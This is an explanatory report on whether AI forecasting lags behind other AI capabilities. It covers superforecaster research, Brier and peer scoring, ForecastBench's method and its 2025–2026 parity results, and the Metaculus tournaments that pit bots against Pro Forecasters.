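# Will AI forecasting lag behind general AI capabilities?

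## What the claim says and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means giving probabilities for specific future events by weighing evidence, without a purpose-built statistical model. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this when a user gives them a question and perhaps some news. For some years their forecasts were worse than those of good human forecasters, even as the same models overtook people on exams and programming tasks. Several forecasters and researchers concluded that forecasting would be among the last mental skills at which AI matched people, and some doubted that AI would ever far surpass the best human forecasters.

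From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person during 2013. With no formula to apply, a forecaster might begin by counting the recent years in which such a death occurred, which gives a base rate (how often an outcome happened in comparable past cases), and then adjust it for new developments, such as a dispute over a reef or a fishing ban. The forecaster also has to check the question's wording, because a coastguard shooting a fisherman may or may not count. The final forecast is a probability, something like 25%, which the forecaster can revise during the year. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), most questions concerned outcomes more than a month but less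 than a year away, and the organisers picked ones for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won that tournament. It recruited thousands of online volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. If their accuracy had been only luck, most would have lost their place the following year, but roughly 70% kept it. The company Good Judgment now certifies superforecasters based on their record.

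The project's best-known result is how far ahead superforecasters could see, and two versions of it are in circulation. Tetlock's book, as Kokotajlo quotes it, reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead. The stronger version, usually sourced to Mellers and colleagues (2015), is about discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It holds that superforecasters discriminated about as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. The 100-day figure is the more cautious one to rely on. Both figures are for geopolitical questions, and the advantage may not carry over to other subjects. Kokotajlo points out, for example, that information about the weather is out of date within days.

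### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AI forecasting will lag may mean different things. In the *late arrival* version, AI passes people at forecasting only after it has passed them at most other skills. In the *plateau* version, AI reaches roughly the level of the best human forecasters and stops there, which is close to what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued. In the *residue* version, AI passes people on ordinary questions, which have plenty of data and close precedents, but keeps trailing on harder kinds. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment expressed the residue view to the New York Times in early 2026, saying that where data are sparse and conditions are shifting, "machines are backward looking by definition". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reproduces his statement.

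A result can refute one version of the claim without refuting another. Suppose an AI system ties with the best human forecasters. The late arrival version then depends on which other skills AI had mastered by that date. The plateau version predicts such a tie, so it only becomes testable at that point. The residue version depends on which questions the comparison included.

People often give four reasons to expect AI forecasting to lag. The first is slow feedback, since a forecast about next year's election can't be scored until next year, while a program can be tested within seconds. The second is that calibration is hard. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time, and knowing a lot about a subject doesn't guarantee that. The third is novelty, because new wars, elections and inventions may differ from earlier ones in ways that a system trained on old text will miss. The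 fourth is irreducible uncertainty, the part of forecast error that no forecaster could remove with the information available at the time. If it makes up most of the error that the best human forecasters still make, nobody can beat them by much.

These reasons do not all support the same version of the claim. Slow feedback and poor calibration would delay AI forecasting without limiting how good it eventually becomes. Irreducible uncertainty would set a limit, but if that limit is just above the best humans, it gives no reason to expect AI to reach their level late. Novelty is mostly relevant to the residue.

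### Who expected what

In mid-2024 the late-arrival version of the claim looked true. Pratt and colleagues (2024) noted in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* that large models had matched or beaten human accuracy at image classification, basic programming and standardised tests, and proposed measuring them on forecasting, a harder task. They tried several ways of eliciting forecasts from language models, compared the results with human predictions on real events, and found that the models still struggled. Follow-up experiments suggested that the models probably struggled because they tended to rate most events as unlikely. This habit can earn respectable scores with very little insight, because most events in such datasets do not happen.

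A few months later, the first version of ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems and people on the same kinds of questions, produced a similar result. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the leading models at the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median of the general public.

The best-known disagreement about when AI will forecast as well as human superforecasters is between Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, and the economist Tyler Cowen. In July 2024, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), Silver said it would take at least 10 to 15 years, while Cowen said two to three. A year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025), Silver thought his estimate was still about right and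 put AI's progress over the year at around the 40th percentile of what he had expected. Cowen now said one to two years, which he noted was the same prediction.

Their reasons are more useful than their dates. Cowen said of superforecasters, "They're not Einsteins. They just have good methods, and they're disciplined." He guessed that if five of them wrote a five-page prompt for GPT-5, which was then unreleased, AI would already reach their level. Silver distinguished static problems, such as those of the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI had just reached gold-medal standard, from systems whose inputs keep changing. He said language models were very bad at poker, even though specialised programs play it superbly. He also doubted that one can train on a thought process. He said he might bring his own eye for art up to a B+ by studying his partner, an artist, but "in markets, a B+ trader is often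 on the losing side of a trade".

The trader example is a harder test than the original prediction, because a system can match superforecasters without making money against a market full of other good forecasters (Silver said that the answer depends on how competitive the exercise is). The Good Judgment Project has some evidence on whether forecasting skill is a method that someone could write down, and it perhaps half supports Cowen. The project gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and Kokotajlo reports that the training improved accuracy in all four years. When forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only the advice to look for comparison classes (base rates) had a significant positive correlation with success. A prompt can include that advice. But accuracy also correlated with intelligence, political knowledge,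 open-mindedness and time spent deliberating, and only 2% of volunteers became superforecasters, although about half had training in comparison classes.

By October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger had extrapolated ForecastBench scores in a straight line in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They thought Cowen was closer to being right, but warned that the last stretch might be the hardest. The Forecasting Research Institute, which employs them and runs the benchmark, gave a best guess of "probably sometime in 2026", which Tetlock passed on to Cowen for Marginal Revolution's *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025).

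Working forecasters were less sure. Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, published a post titled "Language Models Still Can't Forecast" in July 2025, though he later changed his mind. That November he interviewed Toby Shevlane, who builds AI forecasters at Mantic. Shevlane expected that within a few months it would no longer be clear that human professionals forecast better than systems like his.

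*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the institute's monthly survey of a large panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the fifth wave, from February 2026, participants said when they expected AI to beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

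Good Judgment, which quotes those medians, objects to reading them as enthusiasm. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the rationales it reproduces give some support to its objection. Some participants pointed out that the human baseline came from a single exercise in 2024, and that many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. Others noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually reach the milestone by chance. One superforecaster disagreed, calling the last bit of improvement "brutally hard" because it requires excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident. A participant can predict an early year for the milestone and still think little of it, so the medians are better evidence about a particular benchmark than about forecasting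 in general.

They should also be treated with care because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament, 38 of whose questions had resolved by mid-2025.

### The Brier score

All these predictions presuppose a way of saying who forecasts better. The usual measure is the Brier score. Take the forecast probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square the difference, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Older work, including the figures in Kokotajlo, uses a version that adds up the errors for both outcomes and therefore runs from 0 to 2. Halve those numbers for yes-or-no questions before comparing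 them with modern ones.)

A single outcome says little about a forecast, so it helps to ask what score a forecast should expect. Let q be the true chance of the event and p the forecast. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1−p)². With probability 1−q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1−q) + (p−q)².

The term q(1−q) does not depend on the forecast. It is largest for a fair coin toss, at 0.25, and is zero when the outcome is certain. The term (p−q)² is the penalty for missing the true chance. It is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants a good score has no reason to report a probability above or below their honest estimate.

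Here is the arithmetic for an event with a true chance of 0.7:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 0.7 probability, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, where lower is better. Nearly all of the second forecaster's score comes from the event's own uncertainty. An overconfident forecaster who says 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, the same as one who says 0.5, despite leaning the right way.

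Because the gap between 0.21 and 0.22 is small, it takes many questions to tell which of two good forecasters is better. The perfect forecaster gets the worse score whenever this event fails to happen, which is 30% of the time. If all the questions were independent and like this one, it would take roughly 340 of them before the perfect forecaster's expected lead reached twice its standard error. Real question sets are messier, but when two strong forecasters are compared on a hundred questions, one should often expect "no detectable difference" even if one of them is better.

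Nobody observes q, so a raw Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who answers 10% every time without reading the questions is perfectly calibrated, has no discrimination, and scores 0.09. That is slightly better than the 0.096 that the superforecaster median earned in ForecastBench's first round, on a different and harder set. Pratt and colleagues found that their models tended to call most things unlikely, which helps their scores in the same way. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a claim that a system gets 85% of questions right means nothing unless one knows the questions, so the only sound procedure is to compare forecasters with one another.

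### What "human level" means

Whether an AI system forecasts at human level also depends on which humans it is compared with. On 498 shared questions in that first round, *ForecastBench* (2025) reports a score of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.121 for the public's, though the public median was closer to the truth on 22% of the questions. An AI system scoring 0.11 on that set would have beaten the public median but not the superforecaster median.

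The crowd on a forecasting platform falls between those two groups, since its members have at least chosen to forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used two quarters of tournament data from the platform Metaculus and found that frontier models seemed to beat the human crowd but did much worse than a group of experts. Lu initially called these experts superforecasters but later dropped the term. They were Metaculus forecasters with good track records, which is a different group. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, similarly found that bots were better than the public, competitive with active forecasters, and worse than the best forecasters.

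An AI can be compared with one top forecaster or with several combined, and the formula above shows why the choice matters. Suppose the true chance is again 0.7 and two forecasters say 0.6 and 0.8. Each has an expected score of 0.22. Their average forecast, 0.7, has an expected score of 0.21, which is the best possible. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, and the averaged forecast never gets a worse Brier score than the members' mean score. The median, which ForecastBench uses, lacks that guarantee but usually benefits in the same way. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post complained on these grounds that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters was unfair to the model. The complaint is fair if the question is whether AI forecasts as well as one superforecaster, but the group is the right comparison for someone who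 could hire all of its members.

Comparing teams can lead to a different conclusion than comparing individuals. In the spring 2026 tournament at Metaculus, a combined team of leading bots finished behind a combined team of ten Pro Forecasters, top forecasters whom the platform selects and pays, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. Metaculus trusts the team comparison more because luck is more likely to change the order of a long list of individuals.

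Even the combined forecasts of top forecasters may fall short of what people can do. In the Good Judgment Project, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench leaves out teamwork, advanced methods of combining forecasts, and updating forecasts as news comes in. Human baselines also become outdated, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with human performance from 2024.

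In July 2026 several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from that superforecaster baseline, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September an AI system won a Metaculus Cup.

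## How AI systems compare with superforecasters on ForecastBench

The July 2026 claim of parity rests on a single benchmark, ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024. It is the only leaderboard that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks the institute gives AI systems several hundred questions about future events, and a program scores the answers as the outcomes become known. Leakage occurs when a forecaster receives information about an outcome that it should not have. ForecastBench prevents the most common form, in which the outcomes are in a model's training data, because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due.

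### How a round works

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling in a template with figures from a public time series. The sources are ACLED (a database of political violence and protest), the statistical databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo Finance, and Wikipedia. One question from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the past year. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later.

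The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people are already betting on or forecasting the answers. In the same round, they included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of the month.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the schedule for entrants in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The system samples 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions ten days before the deadline. It publishes them at midnight on the due date, and teams have 24 hours to submit their probabilities. Teams give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, with the eight covering dates from a week to ten years ahead.

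Each question comes with a "freeze value", a number recorded when the system sampled the question. For a dataset question, this is the latest figure in the series, such as the current inflation rate. For a market question, it is the market price or the crowd's forecast, which helps a forecaster much more.

The institute runs more than one leaderboard, and news reports have sometimes confused them. The Baseline board ranks language models as released, without search, other tools or market prices. The July claim of parity is about the Tournament board, where teams receive market prices and can use any method, including web search, extra training and combinations of several models. A system joins the Tournament board 50 days after its first forecasts. Until then it appears on a preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions and requires about ten days of results.

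ForecastBench's overall score is the unweighted average of the dataset score and the market score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that by August 2026 the superforecasters had 521 resolved dataset forecasts and 57 resolved market questions. One market question therefore moves their overall score about nine times as much as one dataset forecast.

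The superforecasters' scores all come from one exercise in July 2024, which *ForecastBench* describes. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part over nine days, each starting with 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions. Each question got at least three forecasts, and eight on average. The human score is based on the median forecast for each question.

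In that round, the best AI entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 against the superforecasters' 0.096, even though its prompt included the crowd's forecast. The best model without the crowd's forecast scored 0.136. The models did particularly badly on questions about pairs of events, such as how likely it was that both would happen. The superforecasters didn't answer these questions, so the researchers multiplied their forecasts for the individual events as though the events were independent. Even this crude method scored 0.076, against 0.130 for the best model.

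### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Raw Brier scores allow a fair comparison only when all forecasters answer the same questions. Current models and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so in October 2025 Bastani and colleagues introduced a difficulty-adjusted score. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on that question. This reduces the penalty for a poor forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one.

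For market questions on the Tournament board, the estimate of difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the due date. Suppose a superforecaster and an AI system answer different questions, and both events happen:

| Forecaster | Market price | Forecast | Raw score | Market's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| AI system | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |

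The AI system has the better raw score, but its question was nearly settled and it did worse than the market. The superforecaster beat the market on a harder question, and so has the better adjusted score. Lower is better for both scores.

By Dominus's calculation, the superforecasters had a raw score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, and the market had 0.1003. Subtracting the market's score from theirs gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. The leaderboard then adds the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596.

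There is one more step. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index in March 2026:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' 0.0596 becomes 75.6 on this scale. That is not the percentage of questions they got right. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't would be on the correct side of 50% every time but score only 51.

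Published scores from different dates are not comparable because the calculation includes the average difficulty of the questions. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts had not changed, because the pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's index. Only the gap between two forecasters on the same date is informative, and even that shrinks a little as the pool gets harder.

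Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores. It uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 in one round and an older AI model scores 0.14. In a later round, the older model scores 0.20 and a newer one scores 0.17. The older model was 0.04 worse than the superforecasters, and the newer model was 0.03 better than the older one, so the estimate puts the newer model 0.01 behind the superforecasters even though they answered different questions.

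A chain like this works only if the older model forecasts equally well in both rounds. But a model's knowledge goes out of date, which would make later questions look harder than they are and overstate the newer model's skill. Presumably for this reason, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data ends.

### The results from October 2025 to August 2026

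The gap on the Tournament board closed unevenly, and the projected date of parity moved later before AI systems got there:

| Date | Best AI systems | Gap to superforecasters (Brier) | Projected parity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.020 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) |
| January 2026 | Grok 4.20 preview, Cassi AI | 0.017 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |
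| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 preview, Cassi AI | 0.017 | March 2027 (February 2026 to January 2028) |
| July 2026 | Cassi AI | not statistically detectable | |

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives the January figures and estimates that a difference of 0.017 is about one year of AI progress. The two leading systems worked very differently. xAI gave its model, Grok, a question and some search tools, had it forecast eight times, and averaged the results. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built a scaffold (software around a language model) that broke each question into sub-questions, searched for recent information, collected forecasts from two models, and had another model weigh their reasoning.

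Two months later the same two systems still led, so a straight line through the record scores reached the human level at a later date. Kučinskas and colleagues put the crossing in March 2027, or May 2027 using the Brier Index. They call the two-month difference an artefact, because progress that is linear on one scale is curved on the other. Someone looking at the leaderboard that spring could reasonably have thought that AI was levelling off just below the superforecasters, somewhat lower than the level in the plateau version of the claim.

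The stall ended, and AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. January's separate projections were close. They gave June for dataset questions and August for market questions, and an AI system first passed the superforecasters' market score on 29 June.

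The evidence for overall parity between AI systems and superforecasters is a set of p-values. Cassi AI's was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A high p-value means only that the test did not find a difference, which can also happen when there are too few questions. A p-value of 0.14 is still weak evidence of a difference. A stricter test would measure how large a human lead the results can rule out. The projections were about the AI score meeting the human score, which is a harder condition than being statistically indistinguishable from it.

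On market questions, Cassi AI's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecaster median. The institute considered this important because market questions often call for judgement about one-off events. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, equivalent to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059. By 10 August, Cassi AI's system led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6.

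However, a lead of one index point is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Dominus puts Cassi AI's adjusted score at −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' at −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). The scores differ by about 0.005, while each interval is about 0.035 wide. Halving the width of the superforecasters' interval would require roughly four times as many questions.

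According to the July announcement, 17 submissions also ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, up from one shortly before. The top three were from a company called Torchcast. This is good evidence that AI is now strong on dataset questions, but rankings on that board can change quickly. In March, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below as more questions resolved.

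### Copying the market price

Entrants on the Tournament board see the market price, and a system that repeats it will score fairly well without doing any forecasting. GPT-4.5 seems to have done roughly this. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. GPT-4.5 led all other models on market questions in October 2025, even though several newer ones had entered.

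Copying market prices also hid progress. On market questions, models were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year on the Tournament board, compared with 0.036 on the Baseline board, where they had no price to copy. A weak model that copies already has a decent score, so a better model that also copies has little room to improve.

Dominus works out what pure copying is worth. A system that submitted the price in its prompt unchanged would have had a market index of about 70.9 in August 2026. The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Without it their median index was 51.5, hardly better than saying 50% every time. With it they reached 68.1, which means that they would have done better to copy the price exactly and stop thinking. (These are models without search tools, many of them old, so the 51.5 says little about how a system like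 Cassi AI's would do without prices.)

The main finding of the same analysis is that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than "the price they were handed", and that none reliably beat it. However, the test compares each forecast with the price on the due date, which no entrant's prompt contained. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, on the questions where both are known). The 527 also seem to include the institute's own runs that never received a price, and nearly all of those would be expected to lose. The exact counts are best treated as provisional because they come from one forum author's calculation.

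A fairer count from the same source compares each entry with 70.9, the score it would have got by copying the market price it saw. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below that. So most systems did not improve on the market price for these questions, and many did worse.

Cassi AI's system is harder to dismiss because, although it clearly benefits from market prices, copying them can't explain its whole score. Its January version compared its own forecast with the market price and, when the two differed significantly, let a language model revise the forecast. This step improved the overall score by nearly 0.01. It applies only to market questions, which make up half the score, so it must have improved the score on those by nearly 0.02, if the versions with and without it were otherwise the same. That is slightly more than the superforecasters' whole lead over the market.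 But someone who copied the fresher due-date price would have scored only about 72.3, while the system scored 76.6 in August. Luck might account for some of the difference.

The superforecasters were also given the market price for all 90 market questions in their set, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So they were not at a disadvantage on these questions, because both they and the AI systems started from a good estimate. The comparison is less informative about questions that no market covers, for which someone might most want an AI forecast. The Baseline board is the natural place to look for evidence on those questions, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the board.

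Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI only matched the market, and according to its written reasoning, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI at one point fell below 90%. The Fed cut rates. The decisions were few and similar, and the AI made its forecasts after the meetings had happened, but the results fit the pattern on ForecastBench.

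### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment mainly objects to the 2024 baseline. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that newer models and superforecasters have no questions in common. The institute replies that it adjusts scores for question difficulty. In its simulations, the ranking by adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters happened to get a favourable mix of market questions, and found that correcting for the mix would change their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

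That accounts for differences between the questions but not for changes over time. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, they were easier to beat then, and the old human score overstates how well superforecasters would do now. The score could also understate their current performance if they have improved, perhaps by using AI. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without new human forecasts, and the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

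Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters had many questions, little time and no teams. This is only partly right, because they could compare notes and discuss the questions in the second half of the exercise. But the process was much less thorough than the company's usual one, in which at least 16 superforecasters take a question, other members challenge their reasoning, and everyone can update as news arrives. So the 2024 median probably understates what superforecasters can do at their best.

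The leading AI entries now combine multiple forecasts too. Cassi AI combines forecasts from several models, and xAI averages eight runs of one model. The objection that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model is therefore weaker than it was in 2025. Averaging eight runs probably improves accuracy less than averaging eight people's forecasts, since runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

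Some participants in the LEAP survey expected one of the many entries to pass the human score by luck. Dominus's figures show how this could happen. They include 90 entries that did not clearly lose to the market. If none of these had any real advantage, chance would still put about two of them above the market at the usual significance threshold. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median are the only two above it at that threshold.

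Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system deserve a less strict test because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's comparison group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi AI, because the institute singled out its system for already being at the top of the same leaderboard, and the score still includes any luck that helped put it there. Only questions that resolved after the July announcement would be a clean test. Parity in general looks less like a fluke, because systems from three companies reached it. But they answered many of the same questions, so the same lucky outcomes could have helped all of them.

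The hardest objection to answer concerns the mix of questions. The institute agrees that dataset questions suit language models, which can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates quickly. Good Judgment notes that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a given city. It adds that developers now know the question templates and data sources, which the superforecasters saw for the first time in 2024. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a rival AI system, criticises the benchmark for asking about the ratings of professional chess players.

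The institute can reply that AI now also matches superforecasters on market questions, where judgement should matter more. But some of those questions can also be answered by looking up data. Good Judgment cites two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. By Dominus's count, about half of the resolved market forecasts were for questions on which the price was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little to judge. The benchmark therefore gives strong evidence against the late-arrival version of the claim for ordinary short-range questions, but rather weak evidence about the residue version.

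Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, wants to settle the matter with a direct contest in which AI systems and superforecasters answer the same questions, starting at the same time, with the same access to information and the same scoring rules. He wants enough questions for the result to be meaningful. He says the company has an open invitation to the leading AI developers, but none has accepted. In July Good Judgment added that the contest should run continuously, let participants update their forecasts, include more than yes-or-no questions, and take its topics from people with real decisions to make. These conditions are sensible. Robert de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, has similar reservations. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that AI agents are now close to skilled human forecasters, but he compares recent tournament successes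 to exhibition matches.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. If current systems answer the same questions as the superforecasters, the two can be compared directly, without a chain of older models. Good Judgment expects that a round with the old design would soon have the same problems as the last one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* is less cautious than Good Judgment, and cites ForecastBench as part of its evidence that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions.

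Metaculus already runs a contest in which bots and its own Pro Forecasters answer the same questions, though Hatch distinguishes the Pros from superforecasters. In July, Good Judgment could still cite the Pros' large margins in that contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer 2026 season, the Pros' lead over the best team of bots had fallen to 0.26 points per question, far too small to distinguish from chance.

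## How AI systems compare with people in Metaculus tournaments

Between mid-2024 and summer 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared AI systems with its Pro Forecasters in six seasons. Both sides answered the same questions at about the same time, before anyone knew the outcomes, so their scores could be compared without estimating whose questions were harder, which is necessary on ForecastBench. People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest on about fifty questions. News coverage in September 2026 focused on the Cup, but the Pro comparisons are better evidence.

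### The peer score

Metaculus scores forecasts with logarithms. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, then

peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters).

A peer score of 0 means average accuracy, higher is better, and the scores on each question add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's ln p, so the peer score needs no separate adjustment for difficulty. The score depends on the opponents, so 15 points against Pros is more impressive than 15 points against weak bots. For scale, Metaculus reports that the community prediction, its aggregate of all users' forecasts, averages 14.8 and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

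With only two sides, the peer score becomes a head-to-head score. If an event happens, the bots' score against the Pros is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). If it doesn't happen, the formula uses each side's probability that it wouldn't. Negative scores mean the Pros did better.

Suppose the Pros forecast 70% and the bots 60%. The bots score −15.4 if the event happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the bots' error of ten percentage points gives them an expected score of −2.2. Overconfidence can lower the score far more. If the bots forecast 1%, the Pros forecast 10%, and the event happens, the bots score −230, which lowers their average over 93 questions by about 2.5 points.

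### How Metaculus sets up the comparison

Metaculus pays ten Pros to answer about 100 questions each season, chosen at random from the larger set that the bots answer. In spring 2026, the bots were scored on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Some required a yes-or-no probability, some a range of numbers, and some a choice between several options.

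The Pros and the bots worked under slightly different conditions. The Pros had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts, and could discuss them in comments. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period, so they might see later news, but they could not see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros didn't answer and taking the top ten. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would partly select the luckiest bots. In the first season, Metaculus used nine bots because it found that a team of that size scored best on the bot-only questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

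### Six seasons of Pros against bots

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pro team | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

(The last interval is an estimate worked out from the published p-values.)

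The gap between bots and Pros did not narrow over the first four seasons. The bots scored worse in 2025 than in 2024, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. In the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus ranked participants individually, all ten Pros finished above every bot.

The bots probably improved at least somewhat, because the language models behind them were getting better. One of Metaculus's own bots ran on GPT-4o throughout, with only small changes to its set-up, and fell from 4th of 55 bots in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. Ranks are a rough measure, partly because new entrants start in the middle of the leaderboard, but a fall that large suggests that the other bots got better.

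Metaculus offers two explanations for why this didn't show up against the Pros. The first is that in 2025 it added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which the bots handled badly. In the second quarter they scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −23.2 on numerical ones, compared with −14.8 on yes-or-no questions. But −14.8 is no better than the results from 2024, when all the questions were yes-or-no, so the new formats explain only part of what happened. The second explanation is that the Pros had also improved, after several seasons of working together.

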